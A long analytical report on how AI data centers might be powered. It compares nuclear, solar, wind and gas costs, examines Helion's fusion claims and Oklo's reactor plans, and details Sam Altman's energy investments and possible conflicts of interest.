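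| Meta | Clinton, Illinois | 1,121 | Only 30 MW | From June 2027 |
| Meta | Vistra's reactors in Ohio | 2,176 | No | From late 2026 |
| Meta | Vistra upgrades, Ohio and Pennsylvania | 433 | Yes | By end of 2034 |
| Meta | TerraPower | 690 at first | Yes, new reactors | From 2032 |

The four companies have bought about 7.9 GW of existing output. Upgrades and restarts account for about 3 GW of new power, almost all of it due between 2027 and 2034. Google also backs about 96 MW of upgrades in Georgia, and Meta has a further agreement with the reactor startup Oklo. Any other new power depends on designs that have never run commercially.

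Buying a reactor's existing output can still help if the reactor would otherwise have closed. Constellation makes this argument about its 2,700 MW deal with Google, which it says gives its plants assured revenue. The argument was stronger in 2019, when cheap gas was driving reactors out of business. Electricity is now scarce enough that owners are reopening closed plants, so few are likely to shut plants in good condition. Most of these deals therefore leave other customers with less nuclear power.

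On 2 October 2026, Oracle said it would subscribe to part of the output of Point Beach, the nuclear plant near OpenAI's Port Washington campus. The plant's two reactors date from 1970 and 1973, so the deal doesn't add any nuclear power. Oracle says that, if state regulators approve, it will absorb about $300 million in rising energy costs that other customers would have paid, which may make the deal a good one for Wisconsin households.

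### How much a 1.2 GW campus needs

A campus the size of Abilene would use 10.5 TWh a year if it drew a steady 1.2 GW. This is a high estimate, because real campuses average less than their maximum. Generating that much energy in a year would take about 1.3 GW of nuclear at a capacity factor of 90%, 3.4 GW of wind at 35% or 4.8 GW of solar at 25%.

A solar farm that generates as much electricity in a year as the campus uses still needs batteries at night. If the farm produces almost nothing for 14 hours, the batteries have to supply about 17 GWh. At $200 per kilowatt-hour, they would cost $3.4 billion, which a large technology company could afford. Winter is a bigger problem. If the farm's capacity factor falls to 15% for a season, its 4.8 GW of panels average only 0.72 GW, and the campus is short by an average of 0.48 GW. Overnight batteries can't cover a shortage that lasts all season,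 so the developer would need to build 8 GW of panels, use the grid or keep another plant in reserve.

Wind output can stay low for days, although it doesn't stop every night as solar output does. If a 3.4 GW wind farm ran at a tenth of its capacity for three days, the shortfall would be about 62 GWh, more than three times the capacity of the solar farm's overnight battery. Combining wind and solar helps because they often peak at different times, as they do in Texas, but both can fall short during a still, cloudy week.

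A reactor needs backup too. It shuts down for about a month every 18 to 24 months to refuel, and a campus with only one reactor must then get all 1.2 GW from somewhere else. New reactors may also take time to reach a 90% capacity factor. Inside Climate News found that early data showed the new Vogtle reactors performing worse than the two older ones on the site. A campus connected to a large grid can cover these gaps much more cheaply than a standalone one.

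The nuclear and solar supplies would cost similar amounts to build if the new American reactors meet their planned price of $10,600 per kilowatt. At that price, the nuclear supply would cost about $14 billion before interest, compared with $22 billion at Vogtle's price. Texas has added over 40 GW of solar for roughly $50 billion, according to Inside Climate News, which is about $1,250 per kilowatt. At that price, 4.8 GW of panels would cost $6 billion. Batteries would add $3.4 billion and a 1.2 GW reserve gas plant another $3.4 billion, for a total of about $13 billion. But the gas plant would burn fuel in bad weather, and the batteries would wear out long before a reactor did.

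Either power supply costs less than the computers. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the computing equipment for a data center like Abilene costs about $31 billion. This is why developers care so much about speed. Saving a few billion dollars on electricity is worth little if the campus opens five years late, when its chips would be obsolete.

The IEA's forecast implies about 59 GW of extra continuous demand from data centers worldwide by 2030. Meeting it with nuclear plants running at 90% of capacity would take about 65 GW, or nearly 60 reactors the size of Vogtle's, which is 12 a year for five years. The United States has finished three reactors since 2016, including Watts Bar 2, which Reuters Events' *Vogtle’s troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* notes was a project left over from the 1970s. The 30-odd reactors under construction in China would cover only about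 half of the extra demand, and China wants them for its cities and factories.

Solar would need 236 GW of capacity to produce the same yearly energy, less than the roughly 277 GW that China alone added in 2024.

### The four technologies compared

The figures below are rough. Building times are counted from when a developer has permits and equipment, and the costs exclude fuel, storage and long power lines.

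| Source | Building time | Cost per kilowatt | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear | Over 10 years at Vogtle, about 5 at Zhangzhou | Nearly $17,000 at Vogtle, $10,600 planned for the next eight | Trained crews, heavy steel parts, financing |
| Onshore wind | 1 to 2 years | Roughly $1,500 to $2,300 | Permits, grid connections, federal opposition |
| Solar | 1 to 2 years | About $1,250 in Texas | Grid connections, storage, loss of tax credits |
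| Gas, combined-cycle | 2 to 3 years | Nearly $2,800 | Turbines, with delivery dates around 2030 or 2031 |

The cost column makes wind and solar look cheaper than they are because their capacity factors are low. Per kilowatt of average output, solar costs about $5,000, wind $4,300 to $6,600, and the planned reactors about $11,800. Gas looks cheapest at around $3,100 if the plant runs 90% of the time, but the plant also has to buy fuel.

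New combined-cycle gas plants now cost three times as much as in 2021, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*. Three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi) make more than 70% of the world's gas turbines. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that GE Vernova had 116 GW of orders, with delivery slated for 2031. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW, and Mitsubishi had 35 GW for its largest models.

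The three companies' orders total 220 GW. The world's factories can make only 60 to 70 GW of gas turbines a year, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*, so these orders alone would take more than three years to fill. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) gives delivery times of five years.

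Estimates of the wait for a gas turbine vary. A Siemens Energy sales executive said in April that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026). S&P Global quotes another executive saying the company was booked out until fiscal 2028, with slots for 2029 and 2030 filling quickly. A buyer with money ready might therefore get a turbine a year or two sooner than the headlines suggest, and some buyers will sell their places in line.

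The gas plant at Abilene took only 13 months to build, partly because Crusoe ordered its turbines early and chose small ones. A developer who starts today and wants a large, efficient gas plant may not get one before 2031. The first gas plant for the Pike County campus is supposed to start in 2028, which is realistic only if its developer has already reserved turbines. Gas plants are still much faster to build than new reactors, but for a developer starting now they are no longer faster than solar.

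American wind and solar projects have often waited around five years between requesting a grid connection and producing power. A solar farm built beside a data center can avoid some of that wait. The federal tax credits are also running out, since a wind or solar project that broke ground after 4 July 2026 must be operating by the end of 2027 to qualify.

### For nuclear power, and against waiting for it

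Nuclear power has advantages for a data center. A reactor runs through the night and the winter, and a station with one or two reactors fits on about a square mile. At six acres per megawatt, 4.8 GW of solar would cover about 45 square miles. That much land is easy to find in west Texas but much harder to find near East Coast cities, where many data centers are. Wind farms spread over even more land, though farmers can use most of it.

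Reuters Events reports that the new reactors at Vogtle should run for 60 to 80 years, about twice the life of a solar farm. The Texas solar farms should produce about 88 TWh a year, against about 17 TWh for the new Vogtle reactors, and each dollar spent on solar bought nearly four times as much electricity per year. If the reactors last twice as long, solar's advantage over a lifetime falls to about two to one, before counting batteries or interest. At Chinese prices, nuclear would easily be the cheaper of the two.

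John Kotek of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, argues that American costs will fall as workers and suppliers gain experience, because "the first submarine in the water is never as cheap as the last". China's record supports this. Vogtle's second reactor also cost less than its first, but the saving was far too small to make the pair a good buy. Patty Durand, a consumer advocate in Georgia, replies that "cheap nuclear power is always 10 years away", and the American record so far supports her.

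The argument against relying on new reactors this decade is that they won't be ready. Most of OpenAI's planned capacity is due between 2028 and 2032. Uprates and restarts at existing reactors can meet those dates, as can wind, solar and batteries. A large American reactor ordered now almost certainly can't, and a developer who counts on one will probably burn gas while waiting.

It may still make sense to order some reactors now, because AI's demand for electricity may keep growing after 2030, and a country that waits until 2035 to start building will face the same long wait then. But somebody has to take the risk that AI companies will want less power than they expect. A utility that ordered two AP1000s in 2027 would still be paying for them in the 2060s, long after a 20-year lease like OpenAI's in Ohio had run out.

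## Test results: what Helion and Oklo have shown

Helion and Oklo, the two nuclear companies most closely tied to Altman, have not yet supplied electricity to a customer. Helion, a fusion company in Everett, Washington, has heated fuel to 150 million degrees Celsius but has not shown that its machine can produce more electricity than it uses. Oklo designs small fission reactors based on a technology that government engineers proved decades ago, but it has not yet run a power plant of its own. Altman chaired both companies for about a decade and has since stepped down from both.

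### How Helion's machine works

Most fusion companies plan to drive a steam turbine, as fission plants do, but Helion wants to turn the energy directly into electricity. Its current prototype, Polaris, is 19 meters long and draws its power from thousands of capacitors, which store electric charge and can release it almost instantly. According to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*, the capacitors would fill 150 shipping containers and can deliver 50 megajoules (MJ) in one pulse. Polaris uses that energy, about 14 kilowatt-hours or roughly what an American household uses in half a day, in a fraction of a second.

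Helion starts each pulse by injecting a little gas at both ends of the machine and heating it until the electrons separate from the nuclei, which makes a plasma. The plasma at each end forms a ring, like a smoke ring, and the electric current inside the ring produces a magnetic field that helps hold it together. Physicists call this a field-reversed configuration. Magnets along the tube then drive the two rings toward each other at up to 1.6 million kilometers per hour. The rings collide and merge in the middle, where the energy of their motion turns into heat. Stronger magnets around the middle squeeze the merged plasma until it is hot and dense enough for nuclei to fuse.

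Fusion raises the pressure in the plasma, which expands and pushes back against the magnetic field. This changes the field, which induces a current in a coil, as in an ordinary generator, and the current recharges the capacitors for the next pulse. Helion's *Frequently asked questions* compares the process to regenerative braking in an electric car. Each burst of fusion is short, Kirtley explains in *More on Helion’s pulsed approach to fusion*, so a plant would have to repeat the cycle many times to produce a commercial amount of power.

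Direct recovery would greatly reduce the amount of fusion the machine needs. Suppose a pulse uses 50 MJ. If a steam plant converts 40% of its heat into electricity, fusion has to release another 75 MJ for the plant to break even, because 40% of 125 MJ is 50 MJ. If Helion's coils recover 95% of the 50 MJ, fusion has to replace only 2.5 MJ, which takes about 3 MJ of fusion energy if 85% of it becomes electricity. Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* uses this reasoning to conclude that the company could produce net electricity even if the fuel released less energy than it took to heat.

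Troy Carter, who directs the Fusion Energy Division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that efficient energy recovery would be "a real advantage for Helion" if it works. Relying on it also makes the design very sensitive to small losses, because at 90% recovery fusion would have to release twice as much energy as at 95%. Helion has measured efficient recovery of magnetic energy on its prototypes, but its figure of more than 95% for a full fusion cycle is a projection.

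The plasma rings also make good use of their magnets. Physicists measure this by beta, the pressure of the plasma divided by the pressure of the magnetic field around it. Helion puts beta at close to 100% for its rings and at 5% or less for a tokamak, the doughnut-shaped machine that most fusion researchers have favored. At a given temperature, the density of the plasma rises with beta times the square of the field strength. Fusion needs two nuclei to meet, so its rate rises with the square of the density, or beta squared times the field to the fourth power. Raising beta twentyfold therefore increases the fusion rate as much as making the field about 4.5 times as strong. Helion calculates that its plasma in a 10-tesla field would produce more fusion per unit of volume than a tokamak at 44 tesla. (A strong hospital scanner has a field of 3 tesla.) But Helion's plasma lasts about a millisecond,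 while a tokamak can hold its plasma for seconds or minutes.

### The fuel

Helion eventually wants to fuse deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in water, with helium-3, a light form of helium. This reaction produces ordinary helium and a proton. Both are electrically charged, so they can push on the magnetic field. Most other companies plan to use deuterium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, which fuse at lower temperatures but release about 80% of their energy as neutrons. Neutrons damage the machine, and because they have no charge, they fly straight through a magnetic field. With deuterium and tritium, the pulse in the example would therefore need about 15 MJ of fusion instead of 3 MJ, unless Helion added a steam turbine.

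There is very little helium-3 on Earth, so Helion plans to make it by fusing deuterium with deuterium. About half of those reactions produce helium-3, and the rest produce tritium, which decays into helium-3. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so only about 5% of a stock decays in a year, and a new plant would have to get most of its helium-3 from the reactions that produce it directly. Those reactions also release neutrons, so the machine still needs shielding. Helion expects the final fuel to need 200 to 600 million degrees, well above anything it has reached.

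### What Polaris achieved

Polaris began operating at the end of 2024. On 13 February 2026, a week before Altman's interview in New Delhi, Helion (2026) announced that it had reached 150 million degrees and become the first private company to achieve measurable fusion with deuterium and tritium. Helion's previous record, set by its Trenta prototype, was about 100 million degrees. The industry generally treats 100 million as the minimum for a commercial plant, according to Blum (2026), in *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*. Helion's claim to be first applies only to private companies, since the publicly funded JET tokamak in England first used the same fuel in 1991.

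The evidence that fusion took place is good. In *How we conducted and measured D-T fusion*, Hua (2026) describes how Helion's staff checked the machine with ordinary deuterium pulses before firing the first pulse with tritium. The detectors picked up about ten times the usual neutron signal, and the team ran five more tritium pulses that day. Neutrons from deuterium and tritium carry nearly six times as much energy as neutrons from deuterium alone, and diamond detectors recorded the higher energy. Helium nuclei from the reaction left tiny pits in plastic behind a metal filter, and copper foils showed radioactivity that only the faster neutrons could cause. A mistake in one instrument could not explain all of these results. Ryan McBride, a fusion expert at the University of Michigan, reviewed data from the tests and said he saw evidence of both the fusion and the temperature, although Helion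 chose which outside experts to quote.

The tests showed much less about how close Helion is to a power plant. Deuterium fuses far more readily with tritium than with itself, so most of the tenfold increase probably came from the change of fuel. Hua gave no figure for the total energy released and wrote that the analysis was continuing. He also wrote that Helion had to form larger, more stable rings and use more power and stronger magnets to increase fusion "by orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold. Fusion requires a high temperature, but the energy released also depends on the plasma's density and how long it stays hot.

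### Net electricity, and a smaller goal

Helion's Polaris had not produced net electricity by February 2026. Helion had promised this in 2021 and expected it as soon as 2024, according to Neuhauser's Axios report, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026). In July 2025, a spokesperson expected Polaris to "demonstrate electricity this year", according to S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025). Helion missed that date too, and on 18 May 2026 it still listed electricity from fusion among the things it had to demonstrate.

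Meanwhile, Helion stopped using the term "net electricity" for Polaris. Its *Converting fusion energy into electricity* explains that the term wasn't as clear as the company had intended and that the goal is now to "demonstrate electricity from fusion". This goal is much easier to meet. If a pulse used 50 MJ and returned 47.51 MJ, including 0.01 MJ from fusion, Helion could say it had made electricity from fusion despite a net loss of 2.49 MJ.

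Even the smaller goal takes careful measurement. Helion plans to compare the voltage of its capacitors before and after each pulse. The energy in a capacitor depends on the square of its voltage, so engineers would have to measure the voltage to about one part in ten thousand to detect a gain of 0.01 MJ in a 50 MJ bank. They would also have to show that the extra energy came from fusion and not from neighboring circuits.

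Helion is right that net electricity can be defined in different ways. One engineer may count only the energy that enters and leaves the capacitors, while another includes the pumps, cooling and fuel processing. Helion could have avoided the confusion by stating what it was counting. Net electricity is still the result that matters to a customer, because Microsoft can buy only what is left after the plant has met its own needs.

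### Physicists' objections

John Slough, one of Helion's founders, is now among its strongest critics. He spent decades studying these plasma rings at the University of Washington and at his own company, where he hired Kirtley around 2008. Slough compares a ring to a spinning top, which is stable until something disturbs it. He told Scientific American that firing two rings together at high speed and then compressing them causes a "catastrophic" loss of the magnetic field that holds the plasma together. He also sees no way for the design to reach the conditions that helium-3 requires. Kirtley replies that Slough relies on outdated one-dimensional models, and that many instabilities "do not have enough time to grow" during the short pulse.

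A second dispute is about how long the plasma must hold its heat. *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (Journal of Fusion Energy, June 2026) is almost certainly the paper by the French physicist Timothée Nicolas that Neuhauser cites. According to the paper, a machine of this type needs a confinement time of more than 10 milliseconds if its peak magnetic field is below 25 tesla. Helion designed Polaris for just over 15 tesla and says it needs only hundreds of microseconds to a few milliseconds.

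The published energy confinement times are much shorter than the 10 milliseconds in the 2026 paper. An earlier Helion machine held its energy for 40 microseconds at 8 tesla, according to *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program* (2019), a review of a US government research program. That is 1/250 as long. Helion has since reported plasmas that lasted more than a millisecond, but a plasma can last after losing most of its heat.

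Nicolas also calculates that most of the magnetic energy fills the space around the plasma and never heats it. The machine therefore has to move a lot of energy in and out of its magnets to heat a small amount of fuel, and losing a few percent of that energy could cancel out everything fusion adds. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", but also described himself as pessimistic about all fusion companies. Helion answers that its circuits can recover far more energy than older machines did, and lists the same critical paper beneath that answer on its website. Better recovery would help, but Helion would still need to produce enough fusion energy to cover the remaining losses.

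A 2023 paper by Kirtley and his colleague Richard Milroy assumes that the nuclei stay much hotter than the electrons. That would help greatly, because electrons add to the pressure without fusing, and hot ones radiate energy away. But the nuclei heat the electrons whenever they collide. Karl Lackner, of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in Germany, and his colleagues calculate that these collisions make the requirements "much more demanding" than the paper suggests. Helion replies that the nuclei only have to stay hotter until the pulse is over.

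Helion is relying on short pulses to answer both Slough and Lackner, since a short pulse gives instabilities less time to grow and electrons less time to heat up. But the fuel also has less time to fuse, which worsens the problem Nicolas describes. Stronger magnets could make up for this because the fusion rate rises steeply with magnetic field strength. Larger plasma rings could too, but Helion acknowledges that rings become harder to keep stable as they grow. It hopes to compensate by making them longer.

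Helion hasn't published enough data for outsiders to tell whether the company or its critics are right. "They don't publish, and that's a stance they take," Carter said. The company says it shares some results in papers, at conferences and with regulators, but keeps other data private. *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression* (2025), a study of how Helion's rings merge, projects an energy gain of about 2 for a plasma with enough trapped magnetic field, but that number is extrapolated from older experiments. The study also concludes that Trenta didn't perform well enough for a power plant. The critics could be wrong, since they rely on calculations too, but outsiders can check those calculations, which they can't do for most of Helion's measurements.

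GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed* reports that Helion is building a machine about 8 feet long to study the first steps of the process, in which the rings form and merge, because new results had raised further questions about them. The machine uses much less energy than Polaris, so engineers can try ideas faster. Helion planned to spend roughly two years applying the lessons to the final design of its power plant, which it had already started to build.

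### Orion's changing dates

The plant, Orion, is near Malaga, Washington, about 130 miles from Polaris. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy its electricity, in what Helion calls the world's first power purchase agreement for fusion. Orion is supposed to produce 50 MW, about 4% of what OpenAI's Abilene campus needs at full load.

Helion's original target was to bring a plant online by 2028 and reach at least 50 MW after a year of increasing output, according to World Nuclear News' *Helion begins work on fusion power plant*. Commercial Fusion's *Takeaways from a webinar with Helion’s Andrew Proffitt* reports that, about a year after the contract, Proffitt said the plant would "start delivering electrons in 2028" and reach the full 50 MW in 2029. When work on the site began in July 2025, Helion (2025) said it was on track to deliver electricity to Microsoft by 2028. Microsoft's chief sustainability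 officer, Melanie Nakagawa, was more cautious, saying "the path to commercial fusion is still unfolding", according to E&E News' *Startup begins work on major US fusion power plant. Yes, fusion*.

In February 2026, Kirtley still expected "first electrons to the grid in 2028", though he told Blum it would be hard. Helion was not yet assembling the fusion machine at Orion, because its engineers were still refining the design.

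Helion's promise of first electricity became vaguer during 2026. The company removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028, Neuhauser reports. In *The world's first fusion power plant*, Helion now promises "initial operations beginning in 2028", without defining them, and describes the 2023 contract in the same terms. At a conference in Boston that summer, Helion's public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, said that "in no universe" would Orion reach 50 MW in 2028. Neuhauser treats her statement as part of the retreat, but it was consistent with the original plan for full power in 2029. Replacing "electricity" with "initial operations" was the more important change.

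Siebens also said the contract with Microsoft requires Orion to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. A plant can be connected to the grid without supplying power, and Orion will need outside electricity to first charge its capacitors. Helion might therefore be able to meet that requirement before it sells any power. Scientific American and GeekWire report that Helion faces financial penalties if it fails to deliver, but the full contract isn't public and Microsoft declined to comment to Neuhauser.

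The date for full power has since moved too. On 23 November 2026, Heatmap's *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) gave Helion's new timeline as full power by the end of 2030. That is a year or two later than the plan for 2029. The article is based on an interview with Kirtley, but the wording is Heatmap's, and the closest statement from Helion itself is Siebens's remark. Even the new date is very ambitious for a company that has yet to demonstrate any electricity from fusion.

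Orion has made faster progress with regulators. In June 2026, Washington's health department granted it licenses for radioactive materials and radioactive air emissions, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026). Helion says no other company has the approvals needed to build and operate a fusion plant. The federal government regulates fusion machines much like particle accelerators because they can't melt down, and it leaves most licensing to states. The licenses concern safety and don't depend on whether Orion will generate power.

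Orion will also have to run far more intensively than any earlier Helion machine. To average 50 MW while firing once a second, it would have to produce 50 MJ of net electricity per pulse, as much as Polaris's capacitor bank can deliver in a pulse. At that rate it would fire 10,000 times in under three hours, while Trenta took two years to fire 10,000 high-power pulses. Helion could fire Orion more often and get less electricity from each pulse, but the switches, magnets and capacitors would wear out sooner. The company lists the repetition rate and the durability of its materials among its main remaining risks.

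### The reported deal with OpenAI

In March 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks to buy electricity from Helion. OpenAI would receive 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035, with an initial guarantee of 12.5% of Helion's production, according to The Next Web's summary of the report, *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*. These terms all come from one anonymous source.

At 50 MW per machine, OpenAI would need 100 machines (5 GW) by 2030 and 1,000 (50 GW) by 2035. If the 5 GW is 12.5% of Helion's output, Helion would need 800 machines producing 40 GW by 2030. That 40 GW is about two thirds of the extra supply the IEA forecasts the world's data centers will need by then.

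If Helion finished Orion at the end of 2028 and then built machines until the end of 2030, it would have to complete almost one a week to supply OpenAI alone, and more than one a day to reach 800. On Helion's latest timeline, Orion may not reach full power until the end of 2030, so Helion would have to build the other 799 before it knew whether the first one worked properly. Helion plans to make its machines in a factory, which would eventually speed up production. But a factory can't build hundreds of copies of an unfinished design, and each site would also need permits and a grid connection.

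Another possible reading is that OpenAI would be entitled to 12.5% of whatever Helion produces, and that 5 GW is only a hope. Helion could keep that promise much more easily. If it had ten machines in 2030, OpenAI's share would be about 63 MW, less than half of what one building at Abilene uses.

No signed contract has become public, so the reported deal is electricity that OpenAI has discussed, not supply under contract. The Next Web reported that the plan depended on many unmet conditions, including the choice of a site, and OpenAI declined to comment. In May, Helion named only two customers: Microsoft and Nucor, a steelmaker with which it hopes to develop a 500 MW plant. Scientific American's June article still described the arrangement with OpenAI as a possible partnership.

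### Oklo's reactor

Oklo doesn't face the same doubts about physics. Its planned reactor, Aurora, would use fission to drive an ordinary steam turbine and produce 75 MW. It differs from most reactors in its coolant and the speed of its neutrons.

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases fast neutrons that can split other nuclei. Most power reactors use water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium more easily. Aurora is a fast reactor, which means it doesn't slow the neutrons and needs richer fuel to keep the reaction going, but it could also burn plutonium and other heavy elements from used fuel. Its coolant is liquid sodium, which barely slows neutrons and stays liquid up to about 880°C at normal pressure, so the reactor doesn't need the thick pressure vessel of a water-cooled plant. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water.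 Japan's Monju reactor had a sodium fire in 1995 and barely ran again.

The best evidence for Oklo's design comes from Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled government reactor that ran in Idaho from 1964 to 1994 and produced about 20 MW. In April 1986, engineers disabled the automatic shutdown and cut the flow of coolant at full power. The core heated up and expanded, more neutrons escaped from it, and the chain reaction died down without anyone intervening. The test showed that a small sodium-cooled reactor can survive a serious failure, but not that Oklo can build one almost four times as powerful at a price customers will pay.

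### Licensing, fuel and customers

Oklo applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in March 2020 for a license to build and run a 1.5 MW reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. The NRC refused in January 2022 because its staff found significant gaps in Oklo's answers to repeated questions about possible accidents and about which parts of the plant were important for safety. The NRC did not conclude that the reactor was unsafe, and Oklo could apply again. The agency's greater familiarity with water-cooled plants probably doesn't explain the refusal, since in December 2023 it approved construction of a Kairos Power test reactor cooled by molten salt.

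Oklo has since changed the design a great deal. The 1.5 MW version used sealed heat pipes to carry heat out of the core, while the 75 MW version pumps sodium through it. In July 2025, NRC staff finished a preliminary review of the first part of a new application and found no significant gaps. In August, the Department of Energy chose Aurora for a pilot program in which the department itself authorizes new reactors. Oklo chose that route for its first plant in Idaho, but it will still need NRC approval for ordinary commercial plants elsewhere. The department's route may well be faster, but it is less independent because the department wants these reactors built and is supplying the fuel for this one.

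Fuel could limit Oklo's growth even if the first reactor works. Most American reactors use uranium in which less than 5% is the isotope that splits easily, while Aurora needs uranium with up to 20%. The Department of Energy has set aside 5 metric tons for Oklo, recovered from the old Idaho reactor's fuel, but no similar stock exists for dozens of later plants. Russia was long the only commercial supplier, and the main American producer, Centrus, had made only about 0.9 tons by the middle of 2025. Centrus enriches uranium in Pike County, Ohio, at the former government complex where OpenAI has leased its largest campus. Oklo also plans to recycle used nuclear fuel at a plant in Tennessee, which it would still have to license and build.

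Oklo has a long list of customers but little track record. In December 2024 it signed a framework agreement with the data center company Switch for 12 GW by 2044, which would take 160 reactors. The agreement isn't binding, and Oklo told investors in its annual report for 2024 that it had no binding contract to deliver electricity to anyone. Its January 2026 deal with Meta is more substantial because Meta agreed to pay part of the money in advance. That deal covers up to 1.2 GW, or 16 reactors, with the first due as early as 2030 and the rest by 2034. These reactors would also be in Pike County.

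Oklo broke ground on the first Aurora in Idaho in September 2025, when it aimed to start the plant in late 2027 or early 2028. That would be very fast for a first reactor, since even the water-cooled one at Darlington is running two years late. If Oklo finishes on time, it will have about two years to learn from one 75 MW plant before Meta's first reactors are due.

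## Financial disclosures: Altman's energy investments

When Altman called for "nuclear or wind and solar" in New Delhi, he chaired Helion and owned roughly a third of it, a stake worth about $1.7 billion on paper. He didn't mention the stake in his answer. Its size became public only in May 2026, when he testified in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

### What Altman held on 20 February 2026

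Altman testified that he was friends with Helion's founders and first invested in 2015, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he has been a shareholder since 2014. He became chair in 2015, shortly after recruiting Helion into Y Combinator, and in 2021 he put $375 million into a $500 million funding round, GeekWire reports. Axios called this his largest personal investment.

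Altman paid $375 million for Helion shares in one funding round, though some articles have used that figure as the size of his stake. A better figure comes from a document that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed in court. It lists Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, at their fair market value on 31 December 2025, seven weeks before the New Delhi interview. Helion accounts for about $1.65 billion of a total of more than $2 billion. That $1.65 billion is about 30.5% of the $5.4 billion at which investors had valued Helion in January 2025, so whoever prepared the document probably used the price from that round.

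Altman had held no post at Oklo since April 2025, when he stepped down as chair to "avoid conflict of interest" and let OpenAI pursue energy deals with it, according to The Next Web. He may have kept his shares. Oklo has traded on the New York Stock Exchange since May 2024, when it merged with AltC, a shell company that Altman ran. Directors of a listed company must report their shares and trades, while an outside shareholder generally has to report a stake only above 5%. Filings from his time as chair are therefore an unreliable guide to what he held in February 2026. Oklo's absence from the court list doesn't show that he had sold, because the list covers only companies that had dealt with OpenAI.

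He had also invested in solar power. In April 2024 the startup Exowatt, which stores the sun's heat to generate electricity after dark, named him as an investor in its first $20 million of funding. Even the full $20 million would be about a twentieth of what he put into Helion in 2021. According to Business Today, he has stakes in hundreds of startups, which may include other energy companies.

These holdings matter more because Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly and earned a salary of $66,000 there in 2024. Tech Brew reports that he admitted in court to having an indirect stake through Y Combinator's investment. Reuters cites a Forbes estimate of $4 billion for his net worth. His Helion stake would be about two fifths of that at the price in the court document.

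If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million for electricity, Altman's share of Helion's gain would be about $30 million, and his share of OpenAI's loss would probably be tiny. Most chief executives own a lot of their company's stock, so they lose money when it overpays. Altman has other reasons to want OpenAI to succeed, including his job and reputation, but they are harder to quantify.

### What happened after the interview

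On 23 March 2026, a month after the interview, Altman announced that he had left Helion's board because Helion and OpenAI were starting to explore working together "at significant scale". He said he would keep his financial interest and stay out of any negotiations between the two companies (Lamba, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*). Some later articles still incorrectly call him Helion's chair.

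OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement the same month. Altman testified that he knew of it but not its details. Business Today reports that it gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 GW by 2035, so it seems to have come out of the talks that Axios reported in March. Altman told the court that OpenAI had not yet bought or received any power from Helion, and that an earlier agreement from 2024 gave it the chance to do so later.

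According to the Wall Street Journal, Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion as part of a $1 billion round that would have valued Helion at around $35 billion. Helion was running low on cash and had missed its own deadlines for demonstrating electricity generation. OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted the technology, and OpenAI declined. Business Today doesn't date the proposal, so it could have come before or after the New Delhi interview.

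Without OpenAI's money, Helion cut its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. On 4 June it announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, nearly three times its January 2025 valuation, according to Mathur. Helion had heated its fuel to a record temperature since that earlier round, but it hadn't produced electricity from fusion.

In October the US government said it planned to invest $175 million in Helion for non-voting shares, according to *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish report based on the Financial Times. The money would come from the Commerce Department, under the law that subsidizes American chip factories, and would help Helion develop high-voltage semiconductors for its plants. At June's valuation, $175 million would buy about 1.1% of the company. The deal would make the government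 a part-owner of Helion alongside Altman, its largest individual shareholder. OpenAI, which he runs, has asked the government to support fusion.

### Why the valuation isn't the value of the stake

A startup's valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. In June, investors paid $465 million for 3% of Helion, which valued the whole company at about $15.5 billion. If Altman owned about 30.5% beforehand and bought nothing in June, the new shares would have diluted his stake to about 29.6%, but its value on paper would have risen from $1.65 billion to about $4.6 billion. At the $35 billion valuation he had proposed, it would have been worth about $10 billion.

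He couldn't simply collect that money, because Helion's shares don't trade on an exchange. To sell his whole stake at the June price, he would have to find buyers for about ten times as much stock as Helion sold in that round. Large sellers usually have to accept a lower price, especially if they know the company as well as Altman, its former chair, does.

The shares may also carry different rights. Late investors in a startup often negotiate the right to get their money back first if the company is sold at a low price. If the June investors have that right and Helion sells for $1 billion, they would take $465 million, the other shareholders would divide $535 million, and Altman would get about $160 million, or somewhat more if his own shares carry similar protection. That right would also have made a June share worth more than an older one from the start, so multiplying the June price by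 the total number of shares would overstate the company's value.

A higher valuation can help Altman even if he doesn't sell his shares, because a bank will generally lend more against shares when their price rises. Business Today reports that he has pledged startup shares as collateral for a line of credit with JPMorgan and used it to make further investments. It doesn't specify whether the pledged shares include Helion's.

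### Who has interests on both sides

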